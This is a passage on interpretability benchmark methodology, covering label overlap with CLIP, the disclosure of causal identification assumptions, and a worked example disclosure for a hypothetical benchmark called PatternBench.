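Complete independence is often too expensive, and some overlaps do little harm. If a human audit finds that the label rule is rarely wrong, a lead in accuracy of more than twice the rule's error rate can be trusted, even if the leading method uses the same model as the rule. An overlap is also acceptable if it could only have helped the losing method, or if the benchmark is meant to measure agreement with the rule itself, for example when developers want a substitute for CLIP that needs less compute.

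A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the model that produced the labels. The methods may rely on that model to different degrees, and the one that copies it most closely will have the advantage. If a method agrees with the labels by construction, the benchmark should leave its score out of the ranking or report it separately as a check that the code works.

In all these cases readers need to know about the overlap. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

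Lin and Liu's evidence that papers neglect this is limited. One person examined ten papers chosen from different branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and three more partly did so. Two people then read the abstracts and basic details of 30 papers and again found no such section, but they could easily have missed one in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Neither sample was random, and Lin and Liu don't claim to know how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

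Disclosing an overlap can also become a formality. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A useful disclosure therefore includes an estimate of how much the overlap could change the results.

### A worked disclosure

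Imagine a benchmark called PatternBench, which tests whether methods can find units for 40 visual patterns, such as "striped", in an image classifier. It has 5,000 photographs, so complete labelling would take 200,000 judgements. To save money, the builder has people judge only the 20,000 image–pattern pairs that CLIP rates highest, and labels all the others "absent". The disclosure could read:

1. The labels describe the photographs. A high score means that a unit's activation tracks a pattern in these photographs. It doesn't mean that the classifier uses the pattern.
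2. People judged 20,000 pairs without seeing any method's answers, and found the pattern in 9,000. The pattern names come from a textile handbook. Discovery, tuning and scoring use photographs from three different collections.
3. CLIP chose which pairs people judged. Methods that use CLIP may miss the same patterns that CLIP missed here, and the benchmark would count those misses as correct.
4. To estimate the effect, people also judged a random 2,000 of the 180,000 remaining pairs and found the pattern in ten. This suggests that about 900 patterns are missing from the labels, or 9% of all those present. The 95% range is about 430 to 1,650.
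5. If people's judgements are correct, a method's IoU over all pairs can be too high or too low by up to 0.09. When a CLIP-based method leads a method without CLIP by less than 0.18, the benchmark reports a tie. At the upper end of the range in point 4, that threshold would be 0.31.
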